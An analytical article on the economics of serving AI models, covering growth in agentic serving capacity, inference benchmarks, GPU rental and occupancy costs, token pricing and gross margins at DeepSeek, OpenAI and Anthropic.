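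Li calculated the figure of 4.6 by combining his index with data on chip sales. Dividing it by 2.6 shows that each unit of arithmetic speed in the world's fleet became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents within a year.

Li expects growth to slow from this pace. One likely reason is that the world can replace its older chips only once. For each unit of 8-bit arithmetic speed, a GB300 has ten times the agentic capacity of an H100. If these were the only two chips, replacing every H100 with GB300s could raise capacity per unit of arithmetic speed at most tenfold. Once GB300s supplied half of the arithmetic speed, capacity per unit would already be 5.5 times the all-H100 level, leaving less than a further doubling. After the switch, serving capacity would grow only as fast as total arithmetic speed until a newer chip brought a similar improvement.

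Epoch AI used a simpler method for its May projection. It extended two trends, growth of 3.4 times a year in arithmetic speed and 4.1 times in memory bandwidth, and reasoned that the slower one would limit growth in the long run. It found little difference between short and long prompts. It also assumed that every chip was in a 72-GPU rack from the start, which left out any gain from moving out of smaller servers. In the later estimate, arithmetic speed grew more slowly than the May trend, but serving capacity grew faster.

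The choice of growth rate matters for any forecast. Over two years, a fleet's capacity grows about 7-fold at 2.6x a year, about 12-fold at 3.4x, and about 21-fold at 4.6x.

### Benchmarks that replay the work of agents

The Inference Performance Index estimates capacity for agents, whereas older benchmarks mostly tested chips on unrelated prompts of a fixed length. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well real systems handle agents' long, repetitive sessions.

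Quilici and colleagues built the AgentX benchmark from 393 sessions in which SemiAnalysis used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They anonymised the content but preserved which parts of each request repeated earlier ones. The benchmark replays the requests with their original timing and varies the number of sessions running at once. Sometimes the main agent launches several short-lived sub-agents, each with a fresh context, so a burst of new prompts arrives together. In tests with a large DeepSeek model, one request in ten had more than 272,000 input tokens, and one in a hundred had more than 675,000.

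More than 95 percent of this input repeats text that the system could already have cached. Throughput therefore depends heavily on whether the cache is still in memory, and in the right place, when the next request arrives. A B300 has 50 percent more memory than a B200, and because the model weights take up the same space on both, all the extra memory goes to caches. In one comparison, a B300 server could cache 43 million tokens and a B200 server 22 million. On the B300 server, 91 percent of the input was already in GPU memory, compared with 73 percent on the B200 server, even though the B300 server was running about twice as many sessions.

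How software divides the cache among the GPUs can matter just as much. In one setup for MiniMax M3, each of four GB200s kept its own quarter of the cache. When a session's next request landed on a different GPU, that GPU had to process the whole history again. With 32 sessions, the system reused 29 percent of its input, although it could have reused 96 percent. With 40 sessions, its throughput was 40 percent lower than when the four GPUs worked on every request together.

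MLPerf Endpoints comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs standard tests of AI hardware. In the benchmark's tests, agents work on programming and business tasks. MLCommons publishes each system's results at many levels of concurrency (the number of requests handled at once), so buyers can see the whole trade-off between throughput and speed. The tests also compare the agents' actions with reference answers, which would expose a system that gained speed by making the model worse.

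NVIDIA (2026) lists MLCommons's figures for 32 Vera Rubin GPUs that ran Kimi K3 with 1,024 requests at once. The table sets them beside the Vera Rubin result for 1,536 requests in the previous section, which appears to come from the same setup:

| Requests at once | Total output tokens per second | Tokens per second per user | Wait for first token, slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 41,414 | 50 | At least 4.7 seconds |
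| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | At least 9.2 seconds |

With 50 percent more requests, total output rose by 18 percent, while each user's speed fell by more than a third and the wait for the first token nearly doubled.

Whether the second row represents more capacity depends on what users will accept. Nexithon Technologies recommends judging systems by goodput, the number of requests per second that meet every time limit the operator has set. If the operator promised 45 tokens per second, most requests in the larger batch would probably be too slow, so goodput would fall even though the chips produced more tokens. Scheduling can raise goodput without new hardware. The serving system TaiChi achieved up to 40 percent higher goodput than the best setups that always run prefill and decode together or always run them apart.

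Comparisons between systems also depend on the chosen speed. NVIDIA sets the minimum at 50 tokens per second per user. In the run it uses for comparison, 48 GB300s handled only 48 requests at once and produced 2,210 tokens per second in total. Against that baseline, each Vera Rubin GPU produced 28 times as many tokens as each GB300, or 11 times as many for the same power. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result, but the Vera Rubin result was still provisional when NVIDIA published the comparison. In August, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) had reported a lead of up to 30 times for the same power, based on NVIDIA's own measurements. Even an 11-fold lead would delay the slowdown that Li expects, provided it holds for other models and at lower speeds.

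### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

All these figures are for tokens. The number of tasks a fleet can finish also depends on which model each task requires and how many tokens that model uses. Nobody counts the world's finished tasks, so researchers usually track the price of reaching a given benchmark score and how fast that price is falling.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of a whole benchmark run by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. This avoids making a model look cheap just because its tokens are cheap, when it needs a great many of them. They took prices from archived web pages from April 2024 to October 2025 and fitted an equation of this form:

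log(cost of the run) = a + b × score + c × time

The score enters as log-odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), because it cannot go above 100 percent, and *c* is the rate at which cost changes at a fixed score. The main estimate includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. In that group, the cost of a fixed score fell by a factor of five to ten per year. With all models included, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two.

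A price can fall because hardware gets cheaper, better algorithms do the same job with less computing, or sellers accept thinner margins. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues studied the prices of open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to. Competition should keep the price of such a model close to the cost of running it, so changes in margins should matter less. They divided the decline in open-weight prices by the decline in hardware prices, which left a factor of about three per year for algorithms. If prices overall fall by a factor of five to ten per year, hardware and margins together account for the remaining factor of 1.7 to 3.3.

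*How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, a post on LessWrong, applies the same idea to scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Again, prices fell much more slowly for openly licensed models than for all models together. But the post relies on current prices, and developers of proprietary models rarely change the prices of old ones. In the comments, the author agrees that many providers set prices for fast service, and hopes that using the cheapest provider of each model reduces the problem.

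The factor of three is a rough average. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost fell by a factor of 31 per year at the highest scores and only 1.7 at the lowest. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, they had only 21 prices, and the result is consistent with no decline. The split between hardware and algorithms also depends on how hardware is measured. Peak FLOP/s per dollar leaves out most of what newer chips gain from memory and faster links, so those gains get counted as algorithmic progress.

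A more recent estimate is much lower. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) matched 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers to benchmark scores and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 to 2026, or roughly half. The posted prices of individual models fell by only about 10 percent a year, so most of the decline came from new models that offered more for the same money. Zhu's sample covers the broader market, while the main estimate in *The Price of Progress* covers only the best deals. His result also depends on the choice of benchmarks, since leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data moves the estimate by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the decline he measured, even though it barely changes the ranking of the models.

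### More tokens for each task

As a given level of performance gets cheaper, most users move to better models, which are often larger and reason for longer before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on then-current models stayed flat or rose, even as the cost of achieving any given score fell sharply. Similarly, Zhu finds that the price buyers pay per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell.

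For this reason, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* lists cost per task separately from price per token. The cost per task is the number of input, cached and output tokens a model uses on the company's tests, each multiplied by its price. A model with cheaper tokens than a rival's can therefore cost more to use if it needs more of them.

Agentic work takes 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to data Koparkar cites from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Most of the increase can come from sending earlier context again with each request. In the MLPerf Endpoints sessions, NVIDIA found that the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. If the context grew steadily, an agent that reached the 300th response would have sent about 34 million input tokens in total, although its final context held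 only 200,000. Counting all those tokens would greatly overstate the work required, because a good cache makes most of it unnecessary.

Suppose a fleet's serving capacity grows to 4.6 times what it was a year earlier. If the tasks stay the same and better algorithms cut the computing per task to a third, the fleet can finish about 14 times as many tasks as it could the year before. If instead every chat request becomes an agent task with 15 times as many tokens, and the computing per token stays the same, the fleet can finish less than a third as many. Good caching would make that drop smaller.

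## From throughput to the cost and gross margin of a token

Written out in full, the cost of a token is:

cost per token = price of a GPU-hour ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per GPU × occupancy)

Occupancy is the share of hours in which the chip has paying or otherwise useful work. The formula needs it because throughput figures describe busy chips, while the owner or renter pays for idle hours too. The gross margin then depends on what customers pay:

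gross margin = 1 − cost ÷ revenue

Epoch AI's world totals for Kimi K2.6 can serve as an example. The 48,000 or so Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 hold about 3.46 million GPUs. With prompts of 8,000 tokens they could produce 20 billion output tokens per second, or about 5,790 each. At an illustrative $4 per GPU-hour and full occupancy:

$4 ÷ (3,600 × 5,790 × 1) = $0.00000019 per token, or $0.19 per million

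The $0.19 also covers processing the 8 million input tokens that come with every million output tokens. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, each GPU produces about 1,740 output tokens per second, and a million output tokens cost $0.64. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, each GPU produces about 145 per second, and a million cost $7.70.

### What an hour of GPU time costs

For a company that owns its chips, most of the hourly cost is the purchase price spread over the years the chips last. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, calculates that four A100s bought at $20,000 each cost about $1.80 an hour together over five years. Electricity and cooling add only about 26 cents an hour, so an idle chip costs nearly as much as a busy one.

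Renting a GPU costs about twice as much as owning one. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* puts the full cost of owning a GB200 at $1.86 an hour for a very large cloud company, including power, data center space and the cost of capital, and the retail rental price at $4.00. For the GB300, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives $2.31 to own and $5.00 to rent. For the mix of racks in the example, the averages are $2.06 an hour to own a GPU and $4.44 to rent one.

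Contract length matters even more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data center builders earn per megawatt of capacity. The cloud company CoreWeave gets about $40 million per megawatt a year on contracts of three to six months, while five-year contracts bring between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. SemiAnalysis puts the power draw, including cooling and other equipment, at 1.87 kilowatts for each GB200 and 2.12 for each GB300. If the contracts covered these chips, the short ones would cost about $9 per GPU-hour and the five-year ones between $2.20 and $4.20. This conversion is rough, because the contracts may cover other chips and companies don't all count megawatts the same way.

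With these prices in place of the $4, a million output tokens and their inputs cost:

| Price per GPU-hour | 8,000-token prompts | 25,000-token prompts | 128,000-token prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.06 (owned by a large cloud company) | $0.10 | $0.33 | $3.95 |
| $4.44 (retail rental) | $0.21 | $0.71 | $8.52 |
| $9.04 (contract of three to six months) | $0.43 | $1.45 | $17.36 |

Published rents for the same chip also differ. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). In December, S&P Global's pricing service Platts began publishing daily benchmark prices for four Nvidia chips (吳, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, 2026). Platts gives each price per GPU-hour and per million output tokens. The list includes the H100 and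 the B300 but not the 72-GPU racks.

The cost of a token depends on throughput as well as GPU rent. If rents rise by half while better software doubles the number of tokens per GPU, each token becomes a quarter cheaper to produce. GPU rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell, and Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, infers that the cost of providing AI exceeds what companies can charge for it, by a growing amount. The two trends don't establish that, because throughput may also have risen.

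Software can improve by much more than that. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports costs for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as DeepSeek V3. In one setup, multi-token prediction cut the cost per million tokens, including input tokens, from 25 cents to under 6 cents. Multi-token prediction is a kind of speculative decoding in which the model drafts its own next tokens. Phillips may still be right about some companies, but only their throughput and occupancy figures could show it.

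### Occupancy

Halving occupancy doubles the cost per token. At the retail rental price, the three costs in the table become $0.43, $1.42 and $17.

Few services can keep their chips busy all day, because demand varies by hour. If traffic in the busiest hour is twice the daily average and the company keeps just enough chips to handle it, average occupancy is 50 percent, unless the chips get other work in the quiet hours. To even out the load, DeepSeek has offered discounts at night, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has cut usage quotas at peak hours and rewarded customers for working at other times.

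A company can also have more chips than it needs even at its busiest hour. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply after years of seemingly insatiable demand. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* adds, citing brokers, that some AI startups may have committed to more servers than they can use. Such a company still pays for the servers it doesn't use, so its occupancy falls even if its service is efficient. The excess supply also lowers costs for anyone looking to rent chips.

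Chips that run constantly but serve too few users also waste capacity. A half-empty batch takes almost as long per step as a full one but produces about half as many tokens. The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that they need many more simultaneous users than dense models before their cost per token comes down. A small provider can therefore have a much higher cost per token than a large one with the same chips, model and rent.

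### Speed per user

Patel and colleagues calculated the cost of serving DeepSeek R1 on B200 chips for programming work. A million output tokens cost about $0.56 at 50 tokens per second per user and around $4 at 125 tokens per second, so 2.5 times the speed costs about seven times as much. The rent is the same in both cases, but the faster service splits it among fewer users in each batch.

Most of that increase comes from the time chips spend waiting for each other. According to Epoch AI, if chips could exchange data without delay, an operator could quadruple the speed for each doubling of the cost per token. By that rule, 2.5 times the speed would cost only 1.6 times as much per token.

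Suppose Kimi's cost rose by the same factor of seven when its speed went from 35 to about 90 tokens per second. With 8,000-token prompts and chips at the retail price, a million output tokens would cost about $1.50 instead of $0.21. If occupancy were also 50 percent, they would cost $3.

Speculative decoding helps most at these higher speeds. At 150 tokens per second per user, Patel and colleagues found that multi-token prediction cut the cost of DeepSeek R1 on GB300 racks from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens.

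Which hardware is cheapest also depends on how fast each user receives tokens. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in a GB200 rack produces almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in a server of eight. At 130, the rack produces only slightly more tokens per GPU, and its tokens cost more. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares systems at 200 tokens per second with a newer and larger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. With 8,000-token prompts, a million tokens cost $1.41 on a B300 server, $2.10 on a GB300 rack and $5.92 on a GB200 rack. In long agent sessions, none of the systems with results reached that speed.

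### Why response times don't reveal the cost

*Is OpenAI losing money on each request?*, an early post on LessWrong, concluded that OpenAI's prices were too low to pay back even the cost of its GPUs within a reasonable time. The post calculated the cost of a request from how long it took, as if the request had the hardware to itself until the answer was complete.

Estimating the cost of a token from response time can give a figure more than 50 times too high. In Finn's example, two H100s together cost $4 an hour. With 64 requests in the batch, a user waits 13.1 seconds for an answer of 1,024 tokens, or 78 tokens per second. Someone who knew only that speed and the rent would calculate a cost of about $14 per million tokens. But the chips generate 63 other answers in the same 13 seconds, which brings the cost down to as little as 26 cents per million.

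In general,

throughput = requests in progress × tokens per request ÷ time per request

A customer can time a response and count its tokens but can't see how many other requests are in progress. A slow response may even be cheap to serve, since it can come from a large batch.

Commenters on the post pointed this out, and one added that requests also share hardware in a way other than batching. Suppose a model is spread over ten GPUs in series, each doing its part of the calculation and passing the result on. With a single request, nine GPUs are idle at any moment. In practice, the first GPU starts on the next batch as soon as it has passed one on, which keeps all ten busy without making any single request faster.

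None of this proves that OpenAI was making money. One commenter who accepted the point about batching still thought OpenAI might be charging less than its costs, expecting them to fall soon. The estimate from response time is roughly accurate only for a service with so few users that its chips handle one request at a time.

### What customers pay for the same tokens

Most providers charge separate prices for output, for new input and for input that is still in the cache. To compare revenue with the costs above, all three have to go into the revenue for each output token:

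revenue = output price + (new input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price)

Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens if each comes with 25 input tokens and 80 percent of the input comes from the cache. That is about $12 per million output tokens, including about $8 for the input, so the output price alone leaves out two thirds of the revenue.

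At the retail rental price, those tokens would cost $0.71 by the formula, for a gross margin of 94 percent. Even at the price of a three-to-six-month contract, the margin would be 88 percent. The true cost on these racks may be lower, because Epoch AI assumes in its throughput figure that the chips process every input token from scratch.

Yet Epoch AI guesses that Kimi sells close to cost. If so, the real cost is about 17 times what the formula gives. The gap is wider for short prompts. At the same average price for input, a million output tokens bring in about $6.60 with 8,000-token prompts, or 31 times the formula's cost of $0.21. With 128,000-token prompts they bring in about $45, or five times the formula's cost. The gap narrows because the charge for a prompt rises in proportion to its length, while the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the length.

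Much of the gap probably comes from hardware. The example uses 72-GPU Blackwell racks, but many providers use smaller servers or older chips. Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell chips produce 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's previous generation at 40 tokens per second per user, and 65 times as many at 116. Moonshot may not have been able to buy the new racks, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. At 50 percent occupancy, on chips that produce 9.7 times fewer tokens per dollar, the $0.71 cost becomes about $14, more than the $12 that customers pay.

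A provider's costs would also be higher if its customers sent longer prompts than those in the example. The example's throughput may be too high, since Epoch AI extrapolated it from smaller systems.

Epoch AI's guess about Kimi's margin could be wrong too, and we can't check it with the formula without knowing Moonshot's chips and occupancy. Competition probably keeps the price of an open model such as Kimi near the costs of the least efficient providers that customers still need. A company with the newest racks could then earn a large margin at a price that barely covers other providers' costs.

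Patel and colleagues made a similar comparison for a provider whose prices and speed they knew. The cloud company Crusoe sold DeepSeek R1 at 36 tokens per second per user. They assumed that it used H200 chips or better, with the best available software:

| Per million tokens | Price | Estimated cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.35 | $0.226 | 83% |
| Output | $5.40 | $2.955 | 45% |

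Requests with eight input tokens per output token bring in $16.20 per million output tokens and cost $4.76, a margin of 71 percent. This cost is more than 20 times the $0.21 that the formula gives for Kimi, although the two models have a similar number of active parameters and the prompts and speed are nearly the same. These similarities support the view that older chips explain most of the gap.

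The margin of 71 percent is the best case for occupancy, because Patel and colleagues left out idle time. At half occupancy it would be 41 percent. On the other hand, they assumed that no input came from the cache, and cached input costs less to process.

### DeepSeek's figures for one day

In early 2025 DeepSeek published the costs and traffic of its own service, which makes it possible to check the formula against a real fleet. It was the company's first disclosure about its margins on inference, according to The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*. The figures cover its V3 and R1 models for 24 hours at the end of February, as 智东西 (2025), a Chinese technology site, reported:

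| | DeepSeek's figure |
|---|---|
| Servers in use, on average | 226.75, each with eight H800 GPUs |
| Input tokens | 608 billion, of which 342 billion came from the cache |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Speed per user | 20 to 22 tokens per second |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $87,072 |
| Revenue if every token sold at R1's prices | $562,027 |

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek's 1,814 GPUs produced an average of about 1,070 output tokens per second each:

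$2 ÷ (3,600 × 1,070) = $0.52 per million output tokens, with their inputs

R1's prices were $2.19 per million output tokens, $0.55 for new input and $0.14 for cached input, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. At those prices, each million output tokens and the inputs that went with them would have brought in $3.35. DeepSeek reported a profit margin of 545 percent, which is profit divided by cost. Companies normally report gross margin as a share of revenue, and by that measure the profit is 85 percent.

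DeepSeek also reported that each of its servers averaged about 73,700 input tokens per second during prefill, including cached tokens, and 14,800 output tokens per second during decode. At those speeds, the day's input would occupy about 95 servers and its output about 131, which together match the number in use. Input therefore accounted for about 42 percent of the cost, or 6 cents per million input tokens, compared with 30 cents per million output tokens.

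A user who timed an answer at 21 tokens per second would have estimated a cost of $26 per million tokens, 12 times R1's output price, even if they assumed that the answer used only one GPU at $2 an hour.

DeepSeek said its actual revenue was well below the theoretical $562,027 because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got discounts at night. It did not disclose the actual figure. Covering the cost of the GPUs required 15.5 percent of the theoretical revenue. With half of that revenue, the gross margin would have been 69 percent, and with a quarter, 38 percent. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) stresses that the published margin shows only a potential for profit.

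The cost figure is also incomplete, because it covers the computing for inference but not research, training or staff. It assumes a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. At the October 2026 H100 rent of $2.74, the same day would have cost about $119,000. DeepSeek also counted only the servers in use. Their average was 226.75, so the number must have changed during the day, and a company that paid for its peak number around the clock would have had higher costs for the same traffic.

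Still, the throughput is credible, because outside engineers came close to it with open-source software. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 96 H100s that produced 22,300 output tokens per second per server. The engineers put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for its chat model.

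The $0.20 per million output tokens is the cost of an eight-GPU server at $2 per GPU-hour, so it seems to leave out the separate servers that processed the prompts. Each of those servers processed 52,300 input tokens per second, which adds about 8.5 cents per million input tokens. The prompts were also only 2,000 tokens long, and the test didn't include the fluctuations of real traffic.

### Estimates for OpenAI

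Outsiders know the prices of OpenAI's models but not their throughput, number of active parameters or occupancy. Epoch AI guesses that GPT models earn a gross margin of about 50 percent and uses this guess to judge their size. The price of an output token is 7.5 times as high for GPT-5.5 as for Kimi K2.6. If half of GPT-5.5's price is margin and Kimi sells at cost, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run and is probably a much larger model. This estimate depends on both margins, and if Kimi's were also 50 percent, GPT-5.5 would cost 7.5 times as much to run.

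The forecasting company FutureSearch predicted that OpenAI's API margins would stay above 50 percent through 2025. Looking back, it finds that this was true for all models combined but not for the most advanced ones. It cites a separate Epoch AI estimate of close to 30 percent for OpenAI in the GPT-5 period. FutureSearch had expected costs to fall faster than prices, but the overall margin held up because customers used more of the older, cheaper models and because of deals with large companies.

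These margins are hard to compare with list prices, since many users pay a flat monthly fee or nothing. In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it much more than expected (Fortune, 2025).

With a flat fee, the margin depends on how much each subscriber uses. Suppose a subscriber uses a million output tokens a day from a model like Kimi, served on fully occupied racks rented at the retail price. With 25,000-token prompts, this costs the provider about $21 a month, so a $200 subscription earns a margin of nearly 90 percent. With 128,000-token prompts and no caching, it costs about $256 a month, so the provider loses about $56.

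## Whether profitable serving makes an AI company profitable

The optimistic argument about AI profits has three premises:

1. Each token sells for more than it costs to serve.
2. Customers want enough tokens to keep the fleet busy.
3. Serving capacity keeps growing, so the company has more tokens to sell every year.

Profitable serving makes an AI company profitable only if the gross profit from tokens is larger than what the company spends on everything else, including research, free users, staff and chips it has ordered but can't use yet.

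### Whether tokens sell for more than they cost

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 in *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned public share sale, and updated the prospectus a week later. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that it cost Anthropic $2.4 billion to serve its customers in the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.3 billion. That is a gross margin of 85 percent, and Palazzolo gives the same figure in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

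A year earlier, in the first half of 2025, the margin must have been only about 12 percent. Serving costs rose by 135 percent over the next year while revenue grew 14-fold, which implies that Anthropic had spent about $1.0 billion on serving in that half and earned less than $1.2 billion.

Anthropic charges far more than the cheapest sellers. It charges $20 for a million output tokens from Opus 5.5 and $50 for a million from the larger Fable 5.1, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research company. A million from Kimi K2.6 cost $4. The cheapest sellers may be selling tokens at a loss. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) puts the lowest prices below the cost of serving, with private lenders funding the difference.

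Even the largest AI companies find their margins hard to predict. OpenAI and Anthropic have both missed their own gross margin forecasts, according to Muppidi's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*.

### Whether demand fills the fleet

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that world demand was between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second at then-current prices, and that it was growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI projected that serving capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, and Li's later estimate for agents was 4.6-fold.

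The range for demand comes from software engineers, who use AI more heavily than most people. Epoch AI started with reports from two companies. Apple lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which comes to about a million output tokens per person per day if there were 25 input tokens for each output token. Epoch AI then assumed that 47 percent of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers use AI daily, and that all of them use it as heavily as the people at Apple or Meta:

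| | Apple's limit, spent on Kimi K2.6 | Apple's limit, spent on Claude Opus 4.7 | Meta's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per person per day | 25 million | 5 million | 1 million |
| Output tokens per second for 14 million engineers | 4 billion | 800 million | 160 million |

The top figure overstates real demand. The $300 is a limit, and most engineers with such an allowance probably spend less. If 14 million people did spend $300 on each of 250 working days, they would pay over $1 trillion a year, about 15 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

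Meta's average mixes input and output tokens. Each employee would be using 2.6 million output tokens a day if there were eight input tokens per output token, but only about 180,000 if there were 128. The average also includes many employees who aren't engineers, so the engineers may use more. Neither company's usage is much evidence of demand from the millions of engineers whose employers spend less on AI, or from people who don't write software.

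The tenfold growth rate is based on tokens that companies processed. Google's total grew by about that much in a year, and so did a count for all providers by Exponential View, a technology research group. But nobody outside these companies knows which models processed the tokens. If most of the growth came from small models writing search summaries, it would use little of the world's chip capacity. Prices fell while the totals grew, so some of the growth is a response to cheaper tokens. Agents also resend context with each request, which inflates the count.

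Exponential View's total was about 5 billion tokens per second, including input. Running a model the size of Kimi K2.6, the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could process 65 billion to 180 billion tokens per second, depending on prompt length, so use was 3 to 8 percent of their capacity. If demand grew tenfold a year and capacity grew 3.4-fold, demand would take two and a half to three and a half years to catch up.

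Yet companies were already short of chips in 2026. Much of the capacity in that comparison was not available for serving customers, because developers use many of their chips for research. Leading models are also probably larger than Kimi, and Epoch AI's throughput figures may be too high. Comparing growth rates is therefore more useful than comparing levels, although the tenfold rate is uncertain too. By that measure, demand was growing faster than supply, as Epoch AI concluded, but a compute crunch could come anytime from 2026 to the end of the decade.

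### What a compute crunch does to prices and profits

Once a fleet is full, its revenue has a ceiling:

maximum revenue = tokens per second at full load × seconds in the period × price per token

DeepSeek, for instance, could have earned about $560,000 from its 1,814 GPUs on the day for which it published figures, or $205 million over a year of such days. More customers would not have increased that amount. A company whose GPUs are at full capacity can earn more only by raising prices, getting more tokens out of each chip or adding more chips.

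Epoch AI expects a crunch to raise the price of tokens from large models. Businesses that earn a lot from each token, such as those using AI for programming, would pay the higher price, while ordinary users would move to smaller, cheaper models. Their answers wouldn't necessarily get worse, because small models are improving quickly. A company can also ration tokens without raising the price, as Anthropic did with its peak-hour quotas.

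In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's costs rose while its prices fell. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Short-term contracts made up $5.0 billion of the company's compute spending, about half the total. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's statement that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute on its multi-year contracts.

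CoreWeave charges two to four times as much per megawatt on short contracts as on five-year ones. If the same ratios applied to Anthropic, the compute that cost it $5.0 billion would have cost between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion on long contracts, and it would have made an operating profit of $1.9 billion to $3.2 billion instead of a loss of $567 million.

So a shortage of chips doesn't necessarily help the companies that sell tokens. Anthropic had rivals who could undercut it, so it could not simply pass on its higher costs, and chip owners collected the extra money. A developer that had locked in enough capacity at old prices would have kept its margin. When chips become plentiful, as they seemed to be doing by late November, short-term rents fall, and developers with long contracts may pay more than the market price.

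### What the gross profit has to pay for

For a company that does its own research, compute alone can use up the gross profit. Let *s* be the share of the compute bill that goes on serving paying customers, and *g* the gross margin. If compute is the only cost of serving, then

revenue per dollar of compute = s ÷ (1 − g)

If a company uses half of its compute to serve paying customers, at a gross margin of 50 percent, each dollar it spends on compute brings in one dollar of revenue. That pays for the compute but leaves nothing for salaries or other costs. In general, money is left for other costs only if the gross margin is higher than 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of compute used to serve paying customers.

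If Epoch AI's figures are right, OpenAI's position in 2025 was worse than this example. The company used about half of its computing power for inference, and some of that inference served people who don't pay. A 50 percent gross margin on GPT models, which is Epoch AI's guess, would then not have paid for all of OpenAI's compute.

Free users can be expensive. If they receive a share *f* of all tokens and pay nothing, and each token costs the same to serve, the margin on the whole service is

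1 − (1 − g) ÷ (1 − f)

A company with a 50 percent margin on paying customers has a 25 percent margin overall if a third of its tokens go to free users, and no margin if half of them do. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, according to Sacra, and OpenAI has begun testing ads on its free and cheapest plans, which would recover some of the cost of serving free users. Some free users may also start paying later, so a company can reasonably treat part of this cost as marketing.

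Some developers also owe a share of their revenue to a partner. Paying out 20 percent of revenue would cut a 50 percent gross margin to 30 percent. Adding users wouldn't restore the margin, because the payment grows with sales.

A company that buys $10 billion of chips pays for them upfront, but its accounts spread the cost over the years it expects to use them (depreciation). Over five years, that is $2 billion a year. If newer chips make the old ones uncompetitive after three years, the true cost was $3.3 billion a year and its early profits were overstated. This has mattered little to Anthropic so far because it rents nearly everything. It spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). But it now plans to buy chips for some of its data centers.

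### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, so it accounted for at most 27 percent of this expense. The remaining $6.5 billion or more went on research, training and whatever else Anthropic doesn't count as a cost of revenue, which may include free users. By the formula above, Anthropic needed a gross margin of about 73 percent to cover its compute expense. Its margin was 85 percent, so it brought in $1.82 of revenue for each dollar of that expense.

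The rest of the half-year looked roughly like this:

| First half of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Cost of serving customers | −2.4 |
| Research and development | −9.7 |
| Everything else | −4.9 |
| Operating result | −0.7 |

Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs for research and development. That can't be right if Anthropic's total compute expense was $8.945 billion, so the figure is probably the whole research budget, including salaries. "Everything else" is what remains after subtracting the other items, and would include sales and administration.

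On these figures, Anthropic's gross profit of $13.9 billion paid for all of its research and left $4.2 billion. Its other costs were slightly more than that remainder.

The quarterly figures show how quickly the balance can change:

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
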